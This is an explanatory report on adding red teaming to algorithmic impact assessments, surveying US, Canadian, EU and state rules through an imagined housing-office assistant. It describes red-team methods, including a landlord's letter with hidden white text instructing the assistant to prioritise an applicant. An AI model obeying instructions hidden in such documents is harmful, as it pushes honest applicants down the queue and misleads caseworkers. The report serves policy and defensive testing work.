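# Red teaming as a required step in algorithmic impact assessments

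## What impact assessments and red teaming are

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of how an AI or other automated system may affect people. The organisation responsible writes it before the system goes into use and revises it while the system runs. Red teaming is a structured effort, by people or programs, to make a system fail or cause harm, so that those in charge can fix or weigh the flaws. The two practices developed separately, impact assessment from environmental and privacy regulation and red teaming from the military and computer security. Several proposals would make red teaming a regular step in the assessment, but few rules explicitly link the two yet.

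Both practices involve a developer, who builds the model or system, and a deployer, who uses it on real cases. These are often different organisations, so the people who must answer for a system's effects may never have seen its code or training data.

### What an impact assessment contains

Assessment methods differ more in name than in substance. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found no standard process or common vocabulary, but most of the methods it examined involved the same five activities: identifying risks, ranking them, planning safeguards, arranging monitoring and communicating the results. People usually identify risks in a workshop, working through a set of prompts, and the process ends in a document. The institute stressed that ranking is a matter of judgement, because it depends on whose risks count.

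US federal agencies must write an assessment for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The required contents can serve as a template for other impact assessments. The agency states the system's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the current way of doing the work. It describes the data behind the system and whether they suit that purpose. It also describes possible effects on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the measures it plans against harms such as unlawful discrimination. The assessment includes costs, dates for reassessment, and comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development. Finally, a named person signs to accept the remaining risks, a step called risk acceptance.

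Canada's federal government covers much the same matter in a scored questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Officials answer 65 questions about risk, covering the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data, and another 41 about consultation and safeguards. (The Ada Lovelace Institute counted 48 and 33 in mid-2023.) The risk answers can add up to 169 points and the safeguard answers to 77. If a project gets at least 80% of the safeguard points, its risk score is reduced by 15%. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, determines which of four levels the project is in, from little or no impact (up to 25%) to very high impact (76% and above). Higher levels have stricter requirements. For example, a project with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III, but if it has at least 62 safeguard points, the minimum for the reduction,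 its score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II.

All of this depends on what officials write about their own system, although they may have to produce supporting documents. They are also instructed to pick the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so not knowing the answer to a risk question counts as low risk. One topic is the risk that somebody exploits the system, and a team that has never tried to exploit its system could get a lower risk score on that topic than a team that tried and succeeded.

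The idea of studying a project's effects before approving it is older than any of these systems. *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (Moss, Singh and colleagues, 2021) takes the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 as its model. That law required experts to assess the likely environmental effects of a power plant, pipeline or highway before it could go ahead, and gave the public a venue to dispute the claims. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) points out that comparable assessments exist for equality, human rights and data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires organisations to assess "high risk" processing of personal data. Algorithmic impact assessments were still rare at that time. The institute knew of one protocol in use, Canada's, with five completed assessments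 on the public record. ISO, the international standards body, has since published guidance on assessing the impact of AI systems (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025).

Moss and colleagues also acknowledged a weakness in the approach that algorithmic impact assessments inherited. Assessors can cover only "the algorithmic harms that we know how to look for", and many algorithmic harms affect some people more than others, appear only once a system is in use in society, or are visible only in aggregate. They worried less about companies measuring their own systems than about companies choosing the metrics.

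### Where red teaming came from

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Other accounts tie the colour to the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the formal US military term to the 1960s, when planners used a red team to model Soviet behaviour and a blue team to model their own. The method is the same in both accounts. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes it as having some members of a force play the enemy to probe the force's defences for weaknesses. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth began teaching officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan. Some people still advocate this wider sense of the term.

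Red teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency used red teams against classified systems. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" of experts for similar work. Security specialists distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which experts actively search a computer system for weaknesses. A red team starts with a particular adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could exploit.

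*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) made an early call to apply red teaming to AI. It also asked whether such exercises could detect most serious vulnerabilities or whether the range of possible attacks was too broad. Majumdar and colleagues recall that few AI specialists without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a large hacker conference, hosted what was then the biggest AI red-teaming exercise.

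A security red team may attack an organisation's networks, buildings and staff. An AI red team often only types inputs into a model, but it looks for a wider range of harms, including discriminatory answers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) compared the stages of work described in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the security papers mentioned an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or "pre-engagement", the stage at which tester and client settle terms. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, but a deployer who hires either kind of team should check whether it will test both the AI component and the surrounding system.

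*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that AI red teaming has also kept the conceptual frame of its adversarial past, and that current practice favours risks that are easy to measure, fit regulatory compliance or have already caused public controversy. An impact assessment for a benefits system may include many harms that fit none of these descriptions.

### Definitions in official use

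The best-known official definition of AI red-teaming comes from Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It defined the practice as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. According to the order, dedicated teams most often do this testing, using adversarial methods to look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

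The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that the order's definition of red teaming differs greatly from security usage. Most security definitions centre on imitating an attacker. Under the order, red teaming usually involved adversarial methods but did not require them, and the flaws testers looked for did not have to concern security. A tester who poses as an ordinary, confused applicant and receives dangerous advice has done red teaming under this definition.

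The US government has since rescinded the order, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) records, but part of its definition remains in official use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) repeats the first sentence word for word in its glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, citing SP 800-218A, its guidance on secure development of generative AI. The entry omits the sentence about harmful or discriminatory outputs, which makes it harder to argue from the official text that a red team should look for discrimination.

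*AI Red Teaming*, from another US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines the practice as "third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems" and treats it as one part of the ordinary testing and evaluation of software. Read strictly, that excludes a developer's in-house red team, which the NIST wording plainly allows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), like NIST, does not restrict who employs the testers. It describes dedicated individuals or teams searching for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. ISO/IEC began a technical specification on AI red teaming in April 2025, with definitions in its planned scope. A contract that calls for "AI red teaming" without further detail leaves open both who does the testing and whether they have to behave like attackers.

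### One system, examined in different ways

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, Bogen (2025) found that people often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red teaming and evaluation interchangeably. To reduce this confusion, Bogen sorted assessments by purpose, independence and scope. Independence depends on how much control the organisation under examination has over the questions and the publication of answers. Scope runs from exploratory (an open search for harms), through structured (a set list of harms) and focused (one harm, studied in depth), to specific (one harm, measured against a defined metric).

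A city housing office might want an AI assistant that reads applications for emergency housing, with their attached letters, and recommends a priority for each. A caseworker makes the final decision. For the impact assessment, the office writes down who applies, how a wrongly low priority would harm a family, how quickly anyone could reverse the mistake, and which applicants might fare worse. It might note, for example, that people who write poor English may receive too low a priority.

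Benchmark testing means running a system on a fixed set of cases and scoring the results. Here the office might take 1,000 past applications, have experienced caseworkers agree on the right priority for each, and count how often the assistant matches them. The office can then break down the match rate by the applicant's language. The rate covers only the kinds of application in the set.

Red teamers make up their own cases. They rewrite one family's application in broken English, keep every fact the same, and check whether its priority falls. They attach a landlord's letter with a line of white text on a white background, invisible to the caseworker, instructing the assistant to put this applicant first. If something breaks, they record the input, the version of the system and the result so that somebody else can reproduce the failure. In red teaming, a finding is a reproducible failure recorded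 with its conditions, its severity and the people it could affect.

In an audit, someone checks a system against stated criteria and judges whether it meets them. The housing office's auditor might check whether every applicant can reach a human reviewer, as the office promises in its rules, and whether the logs are complete. Some people use the term more loosely; the Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, also counts some broad studies of a system's effects on society as audits.

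In peer review, qualified people who did not build the system examine the assessment and its evidence. Here, a statistician and a housing lawyer could do this without using the assistant. They would check whether the 1,000 old applications resemble current ones and whether the office's conclusions follow from its tests. Canada requires peer review before systems at Level II or higher are used, according to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* presents it as a way to gain confidence in a system's quality and to check compliance.

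The entry about poor English in the housing office's assessment names a possible harm and the people who would bear it. A red teamer's pair of applications, with the same facts in different prose, is evidence that the harm can be made to happen with that version of the system and that wording. The pair does not show how often real families would suffer the harm, which the benchmark or later monitoring can better measure. The red teamer also cannot say how much a lost month of housing matters, so that judgement belongs in the assessment, with the people who know the applicants. Red teaming can also add harms to the assessment. If nobody at the office had thought of hidden text, the office can use the landlord's letter to add a new harm and a new group who would bear it, honest applicants pushed down the queue.

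Those two tests have different aims, and Bogen warns against confusing them. An exercise meant to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad group of testers who can explore freely in realistic situations. To find out whether a particular safeguard works, an organisation may do better with specialists who know which failure they are looking for, and perhaps with a fixed protocol for judging how common or severe it is. One exercise can attempt both. Bogen reports that OpenAI told GPT-4o's red teamers to explore new risks and also to stress-test its measures against known ones. The housing office could do the same, provided it decides beforehand which testers are doing which job.

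### The stages of a system's life

An impact assessment or red-teaming exercise can take place at any of seven stages. At conception, people decide what problem they want to solve, whether AI suits it and what the system will look like. In the data stage, they collect and prepare the material the system will learn from or consult, and in development they build, train or configure the system. Release is the decision to apply the system to real cases, and use covers everything that happens to those cases afterwards. Modification covers later changes to the system, and retirement is its withdrawal.

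Majumdar and colleagues also count seven stages, but they separate inception from design, treat deployment as one stage, and use "maintenance" for what others would call modification. Separating release from use is practical because an official signs off at release and any harm comes later, during use. Canada's tool is a questionnaire that officials complete at the start of design and again before the system goes into production. They then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

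When a deployer buys a finished product, conception is the decision to buy, and the developer has already dealt with data and most of development. Modification can also happen without any new code. In US federal policy, a significant modification is a change to a system, or to its use, that makes earlier tests or documents misleading. For example, the housing office would be making a significant modification if it used its unaltered assistant to rank tenants for eviction.

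## Who proposes or requires red teaming in an impact assessment

### The case for an outside challenge

The people who build an AI system have most of the information an organisation needs to assess it, including which data went into it, which alternatives they rejected and which weaknesses they accepted. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) argued that a law requiring assessments therefore has to rely on the creators' expertise and information, which leaves them considerable discretion over what they examine and record. Selbst expected companies to use that discretion in response to business pressures, chiefly the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability.

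According to Selbst, impact assessments have two goals: to make builders think about social harm early, while a design is still easy to change, and to leave a record of decisions and tests that regulators and the public can learn from. Selbst thought only organisations that feel a social obligation could achieve the first goal, because the rest will do only what compliance requires. The record is useful even when firms comply only partly, and Selbst considered it the main reason to require assessments.

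Requiring red teaming is a short inference from this argument, though Selbst did not propose it. If the people who draft an assessment also control the facts in it, someone outside the drafting team should look for other facts. A red team can do this with fairly little cooperation, because it needs access to the running system but not the developer's account of how the system works. A failure that anyone can reproduce is also hard to edit out of the assessment. Selbst considered assessments most useful where the public has no other way to discover a system's effects, and red teaming by outsiders provides another way, though a limited one.

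In a draft of the article, Selbst doubted that a market of private assessors would solve the problem, because assessors also have incentives to please the industry. They depend on it for money and get more business if they have a reputation for being friendly. Some auditing firms were already offering to work in partnership with the companies they audited.

Christian Sandvig, a researcher who has written on auditing algorithms, gave Canadian members of parliament a different reason to doubt impact assessments. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, he divided the harms of algorithms into those people can foresee and those they cannot, and feared that the second group was "quite large". Moss and colleagues had made a similar point about harms that assessors do not know how to look for. Red teaming helps with some of these harms because testers can run into a failure that nobody predicted,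 but it does little for harms that appear only after thousands of decisions or years of use.

### Proposals that join the two

The closest thing to an explicit pairing of red teaming and impact assessment is SR2, "Red Teaming and Broader Impact Analysis", a requirement in *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024). This white paper was written at the University of Bonn for a certification project that the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia funded. Under SR2, organisations would repeat red teaming throughout development, partly to check that earlier fixes work. Testers would try manipulated inputs, poisoned training data and hidden back doors, look for unintended bias, and examine the security of the software around the model.

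Automated red teaming may be enough for a minimal-risk application, but high-risk ones also need exercises led by people. Corrêa and Mönig would require red-team findings to be reported for high-risk systems. They tie this requirement to "broader impact reports", which disclose the likely social, ethical and environmental effects of using a system, and they compare such disclosures to the warnings that come with medicines.

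Anyone who wanted to copy SR2 into a contract would have to tighten it. It lists the findings alongside the impact report but has no rule for how a finding should change the report. Its example of automated red teaming is adversarial training (hardening a model by training it on attacks), which a developer could do without producing a single finding. On the safety risk scale, a system is high-risk if its failure could lead to significant harm, injury or loss of life, with examples including assisted surgery and assisted policing. People could argue about whether a housing assistant meets that definition, though the catalogue has separate scales for fairness and other principles. Corrêa and Mönig offer all of this as a possible blueprint that nobody is required to follow.

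MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, recommended mandatory red teaming in *AI Red Teaming: Advancing Safe and Secure AI Systems* (2024), a memo for the next presidential administration. Independent parties would red-team high-risk AI before any executive agency acquired it, and again during adoption and operation. MITRE based its definition of "high-risk" on the federal guidance of the time on AI that affects rights or safety, so a benefits system could have qualified. The administration would announce the coming mandates within 100 days, direct agencies to carry out independent red teaming within six months, and publish as much as it could about the results within a year.

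Procurement is a good time to insist on testing, because a vendor that wants the contract has a reason to grant access. However, MITRE's concerns were mostly about security, such as hostile states, identity theft and critical infrastructure. Alongside the tests, it wanted an "AI bill of materials", a record of a system's origins, training and planned checks. Unlike an impact assessment, this record does not start from the people affected.

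A third proposal does name impact assessments. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a 2023 policy brief by Friedler, Singh and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society, draws on interviews and observation of that summer's exercise at DEF CON. It concludes that red teaming is good at finding specific weaknesses in a technical system but poor at judging the harm a system does once people use it. It therefore recommends using red teaming alongside algorithmic impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.

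According to Friedler and colleagues, red teaming works when everyone can agree that a tester has found a flaw, such as by extracting a credit card number or getting past a filter for offensive content. It works badly when the outcome is complex or disputed. External groups need full access to the system, and the organisation should disclose what they find. A company that uses only its own engineers loses the chance to build public trust, and it has to take extra care to include people who are far enough from the system's creation to notice unexpected failures.

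Red teaming should also be part of a broader assessment. It does not work as a general approval of a system, because testers can judge the system only on the tests they ran. Someone must have the plans and money to deal with the results, including redress for people harmed if the system is already in use. Friedler and colleagues recommended having the staff and governance for this in place before an exercise begins. They also wanted organisers to state openly what the exercise can and cannot assess.

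Two pieces of this advice are in tension. Clearly defined flaws make results easy to judge, but a list of flaws fixed in advance leaves no room for the surprises that Friedler and colleagues also hoped red teaming would bring. The DEF CON exercise had such a list, and some participants thought this meant the exercise was not red teaming. A deployer who wants both may have to run two rounds, or at least give testers time to depart from the list.

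### Cost, false reassurance and fairness

The simplest objection to making red teaming a regular step is its cost. Human-led exercises require specialists, time and access, all of which a small public office may lack. MITRE acknowledged that red teaming has to be "properly resourced" to be effective, but left funding out of its memo, saying the administration already knew about it. Developers might also tell assessors less if they expect a red team to publish everything. Selbst warned that companies resist more public procedures and may respond by writing vaguer documents to keep information from competitors and critics.

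One reply is to match the effort to the risk, as SR2 does. Another is for agencies to share the work. If ten agencies buy the same product, they can pool the tests of its basic weaknesses and pay separately only for tests of their own uses. These are reasonable answers for large governments and high-stakes systems, but they help less when a single town buys a specialised product nobody has tested before. In that case, the developer or a higher level of government would probably have to pay.

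False reassurance is a more serious worry. An exercise with few findings may mean that the system is sound, or that the testers were inexperienced, rushed or looking in the wrong place. The official who must sign off on the system's risks may not be able to tell which. MITRE, which favoured a mandate, conceded that testing and repairs make a system "safer" only in the areas investigated, not generally safe. By Selbst's reasoning, the danger grows once red teaming becomes compulsory, because some organisations will then buy the cheapest exercise that satisfies the rule.

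A red-team report on its own describes what the testers tried, so an impact assessment can also help red teaming by listing the harms that matter, whether or not anyone tested for them. Suppose the housing office's assessment names applicants with poor English, applicants with disabilities and families without a fixed address. If the red team tested only for harms to the first group, anyone who compares the two documents can see the gap. This works only if the untested harms stay in the assessment, and a drafter under pressure may prefer to leave them out.

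Fairness is the standard example of a notion that red teaming handles poorly. Friedler and colleagues pointed out that without a precise and widely accepted definition, people will argue about whether a result is unfair. Checks with a narrow scope can also overlook the most serious harm. Selbst recounts *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satirical paper by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin about an imaginary algorithm that chooses which elderly people to turn into food. The paper applies standard audit frameworks to check whether the algorithm is fair, accountable and transparent. A red team with the same brief would look for bias in the choice of victims without questioning whether anyone should be killed.

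The usual way to handle a contested word like "fairness" is to ask a narrower question instead. The housing office's testers do not need a theory of fairness to compare their paired applications in fluent and broken English, and most people would agree that the system fails if it ranks the one in broken English lower. This helps, but somebody still had to choose that comparison over others, and a system that passes could be unfair in many other ways. Whether the office should rank families by machine at all is a question for the assessment and for public consultation.

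Majumdar and colleagues would instead widen red teaming to a collaborative inquiry into what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. Testers would examine the product, development processes, incentives and the setting in which people will use the product. The inquiry could then cover the mulching algorithm's purpose. However, the red team's job would overlap heavily with the assessors', and a deployer would need to decide which group makes the final decision.

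### US federal agencies: assessment and testing, with red teaming unnamed

None of the main rules goes as far as these proposals. The basic text for the US federal government is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that oversees how agencies spend and operate. Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment.

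The tests must reflect the real-world outcomes the agency expects, and the agency must prepare plans to reduce the risks. An agency without access to the code, model or data must test another way, such as by querying the service and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. Many AI red teams also query systems from outside, so agencies that buy finished products already have to arrange the kind of access a red-teaming exercise would need.

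The memorandum lists the assessment's contents as items A to G. Four of them relate to red teaming: B covers the data and the model's capability, C the potential impacts on the public, F the independent review, and G the signed risk acceptance.

M-25-21 does not contain the words "red teaming", and no item in the impact assessment expressly calls for the results of the pre-deployment tests. An agency could therefore keep its test report separate from its assessment. The reviewer under item F looks for concerns or gaps in the assessment, and the comments go to the person who accepts the risk, but the reviewer has no stated duty to run tests or read their results.

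OMB's 2023 draft of *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* would have required an independent reviewer to examine at least the completed impact assessment and the results of testing in a real-world context. The assessment itself had to cover possible failure modes of the AI and of the broader system, including failures that arise from how people use it, which is close to what a red team would be asked to examine. The draft would have barred an agency from using the system if the expected benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks.

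The same draft mentioned red teaming by name in its advice on buying generative AI. It encouraged agencies, but did not oblige them, to write contracts that required adequate testing and safeguards, "including external AI red teaming", against discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive outputs. The advice did not cover conventional systems, such as one that scores and ranks benefit claims, however much harm they could do.

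The final version, M-24-10, which OMB issued in March 2024, instead encouraged agencies to require "results of internal or external testing and evaluation", including red teaming. This weakened the outside challenge, because a vendor could test with its own staff, but agencies would now ask for the results and could include them in their assessments.

OMB followed with a procurement memorandum in September 2024, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), or M-24-18. It gave agencies until 1 December of that year to bring existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into line with M-24-10. It also directed officials planning a purchase to tell the vendor, as far as practicable, whether the intended use could affect rights or safety. This modest provision is practical because a vendor's red team needs to know that a system will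 be used in housing before it can look for harm to housing applicants.

HackerOne, a security company that sells red-teaming services, welcomed M-24-18 for treating red teaming as "a critical element" of acquiring AI. The full title of HackerOne's *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming* also credits the company's own suggestions, so its praise deserves some skepticism. The provision did not last. M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 in April 2025, and a companion memorandum, M-25-22, replaced M-24-18.

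An agency can still choose to red-team under the current rules. M-25-21 lists "adversarial evasion or manipulation" of AI as a source of risk. CISA regards red teaming as a foundational part of safety and security evaluation, and on that view "pre-deployment testing" can reasonably include it. Findings about what the model can be made to do would fit under item B, and those about who is harmed under item C. OMB also encourages agencies to share assessments of AI performance with each other, which would spread the cost.

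Pilot programmes of limited scale and duration are exempt from these duties if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the practices where it can. The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Without a waiver, an agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

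### Canada: assessment and peer review

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases a department's duties on the system's score on the federal questionnaire, and it requires peer review from Level II up. Levels II and III require at least one qualified expert, and Level IV requires at least two. Experts may come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist contractor. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production.

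The directive also requires a department to test, before production, for unintended bias in the data and other factors that could unfairly affect outcomes, and to monitor results afterwards. A department can meet these requirements without having anyone play an attacker or a confused applicant. In the text in force since June 2025, peer review remains the main outside challenge to a department's account of its own system.

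Peer reviewers and red teamers are likely to catch different mistakes. A reviewer who reads the housing office's file may notice outdated test cases, but only someone who attacks the system, or a reviewer who thinks to ask whether anybody has, would find the white text in the landlord's letter. A Canadian reviewer can ask, and since the review becomes public, a department might test its system to avoid embarrassment, though this pressure is weaker than a duty to test.

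Selbst criticized the questionnaire itself. In the version available in 2021, most of the questions about data were yes-or-no or had a menu of answers. They covered whether the system uses personal information, who controls the data, and whether the data come from several sources. If a department answered that its hiring algorithm uses personal information, a reader would not learn why the department used it or whether it made the results more or less discriminatory. The later questions were also the same whichever sector the department selected, although personal data raise different problems in medicine and in hiring.

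Selbst preferred open questions, in which the builders describe every data source, explain why they chose it and state the effects they expect. If a new kind of harm comes to light years later, investigators can go back to that reasoning. A fixed form records answers only about problems its writers already knew about. The Canadian questionnaire has grown since then, but a longer fixed form still has this limit. Red-team findings would supply some of the missing detail.

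Compliance has also been a problem. Selbst cites a 2021 article in *The Globe and Mail* reporting the Canadian privacy commissioner's view that the Department of National Defence had skirted the federal rules on AI.

### The EU AI Act: testing by one organisation, assessment by another

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing by developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", though these developers seldom deal with the people affected. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. An annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example of such testing. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained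 the power to fine developers a year later.

Article 27 separately requires deployers of certain high-risk systems to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers who use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They must describe how, how long and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, and what specific harm those groups could suffer. They must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They then notify the national market surveillance authority.

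The Digital Omnibus, which amended the act and took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Deployers' duty to carry out the rights assessment now starts on 2 December 2027 because it concerns stand-alone uses such as public benefits. The August 2028 date applies to AI built into regulated products.

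A third organisation, the company that builds a high-risk system on top of a general-purpose model, often stands between the two. Article 9 will also require this company to test its system to choose suitable measures against risk, and Article 15 requires protection against inputs designed to make the system err. The company's instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which it tested the system. Deployers must consider the developer's information in their rights assessment, so a summary of some test results should reach that assessment.

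If a European housing office bought an assistant of this kind, a large AI company would test the underlying model for dangers that could spread across the EU, the company that built the assistant would test it for its intended purpose, and the office's impact assessment would cover families in its own city. None of these organizations would have an express duty to red-team the assistant as the office uses it, with its letters, caseworkers and applicants. The record of the model's adversarial testing is part of the documentation for the Commission's AI Office, and the act does not require anyone to send it to the housing office. The office could ask for the record in its contract and commission its own red teaming of the assistant in use.

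### Colorado and the EU's election guidelines: red teaming as defence or advice

Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI, as signed, rewards red teaming without requiring it. The act aims to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Deployers must complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. If the state's attorney general sues, a developer or deployer has a defence if it discovered and cured the violation through adversarial testing or red teaming, feedback it had encouraged, or internal review. To use this defence, it must also follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as NIST's.

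The defence helps only those who repair what they find, which meets one of Friedler and colleagues' conditions. It also gives lawyers a reason to pay for red teaming, so liability avoidance, which Selbst expected to undermine assessments, could instead encourage testing. However, a company that finds discrimination and doesn't fix it has created a record of what it knew, so a cautious lawyer might prefer not to test.

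The act takes its definition of red teaming from NIST, whose glossary entry leaves out the sentence on discriminatory outputs, although the act is about discrimination. The defence also doesn't require anyone to include the findings in the annual assessment. Deployers should check the current text before they rely on any of this, because legislators postponed the start once, from February to 30 June 2026, while they argued over the content.

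The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on election risks come closer to linking assessment with testing. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, and take measures against them. The guidelines recommend that companies offering generative AI conduct and document election-focused red teaming, with internal teams and external experts, before they release a system. The advice is not binding, but a company that ignores it must be able to show the Commission that its own measures are equally effective, which gives the advice more force than OMB's encouragement had.

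### State laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have laws on the developers of the most powerful models, which involve a good deal of testing but focus on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines this as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing such risks, and to summarise the assessments when they release a new model. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

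Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, but auditing a developer is different from red teaming a model. Wrongly giving someone low priority for emergency housing is far below the threshold of all three laws, so a deployer should not expect a frontier developer's safety report to cover it.

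### Who must assess and who must test

The table compares the rules with SR2, the proposal that comes nearest to a complete link.

| Rule or proposal | Who must assess | Who must test | Must the test feed the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal policy, M-25-21 | The agency that uses high-impact AI | The agency, by a method of its choice | Not expressly |
| Canada's directive | The federal department | The department, for unintended bias; peer reviewers examine the system from Level II | The department must publish the peer review; it has no duty to include attack findings |
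| EU AI Act | Public bodies and certain private deployers, from December 2027 | Developers of the largest models, by adversarial testing; developers of high-risk systems, by general testing from December 2027 | Only through the information that the system's developer supplies |
| Colorado's 2024 act, as signed | Deployers of high-risk AI | Nobody has to red-team; doing so can support a legal defence | No |
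| EU election guidelines | Very large platforms and search engines, under the Digital Services Act | Nobody has to red-team; the Commission recommends it | Recommended as a response to the risks assessed |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Large frontier developers, for severe risks | The same developers, under their own published frameworks | Not in any deployer's impact assessment |
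| SR2 (proposal) | Organisations that develop or use AI | The same organisations, with human-led exercises for high risk | Yes for high risk, through reported findings, but without a set procedure |

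## When to test and when to test again

Most of the rules above place testing shortly before release. By then the problem, the supplier and the data are settled, and a red team that objects to those choices is asking the organisation to discard work it has paid for. A single round before release also misses later changes. A deployer therefore has to decide what testers should challenge at each stage and which events after release should prompt another round of testing.

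### System-level and model-level red teaming

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming should start long before there is anything to release. They distinguish "micro-level" red teaming of the model from "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system. At the model level, testers look for the limits of what the model can do, produce unusual cases and try to find risks before users encounter them. At the system level, they examine the purpose, data, suppliers, interface and working practices around the model at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

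The model-level and system-level teams should use each other's findings. In the housing office, the system-level team might learn that applicants attach letters from landlords. The model's testers would then have reason to check whether the model follows instructions hidden in a letter. If it does, the system-level team has new questions to investigate, such as who else can upload documents and whether caseworkers ever read the originals.

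Majumdar and colleagues also want organisations to pair red teaming with ordinary testing. They follow CISA in treating red teaming as one part of testing and evaluation, and they argue that conventional benchmarks are poor at exploring the human and social factors that matter in real use. Red teams should look for both first-order effects, such as inaccurate or biased outputs, and second-order effects, such as changes in users' behaviour or in people's jobs. This requires more than automated tests that send a model one question at a time. However, much of what people now call AI red teaming could become structured, automated testing. Red-team findings should also go into the same records as ordinary test results so that later checks can consider them.

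Majumdar and colleagues propose this approach but did not test it on a system. They acknowledge that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is probabilistic, and that tools to track weaknesses across components still need to be built. Second-order effects are also hard to assess in a two-week exercise. A red team can identify the risk that caseworkers will come to rely too much on the assistant, but finding out whether they do takes months of monitoring.

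### What testers can challenge at each stage

The table uses the seven stages from the start of the report.

| Stage | What testers challenge | Material they need | What a failure looks like | What it costs to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conception | The stated purpose and the choice to automate | The business case, figures on the present process, complaints, a list of affected groups | The system would not solve the problem, or a simpler change would | A rewritten plan or a cancelled purchase |
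| Data | Representativeness and provenance | Samples, records of collection and labelling, a list of who can alter the data | A group is missing, or a tester can plant a false record | New data, then retraining or retesting |
| Development | Components, suppliers and the connections between them | A test copy, system diagrams, a list of outside components | One component passes a harmful instruction to another | Redesign and a later release |
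| Release | The complete working system | A fixed version in a realistic setting, invented cases, the staff instructions | A harmful output or action that others can reproduce | Repairs and delay, or rejection of the system |
| Use | The system together with its operators and users | Logs, complaints, records of overrides, time with staff | Staff act on a wrong recommendation | Repairs and staff training, plus redress for people harmed |
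| Modification | The change and whatever it disturbs | A description of the change, the old version, earlier findings | An old failure returns or a new one appears | A return to the old version, if it still exists, or repairs to a live system |
| Retirement | Leftover data, connected systems and the replacement | An inventory of data copies and connections | Another office still relies on the old scores | Deletion, migration and correction of decisions |

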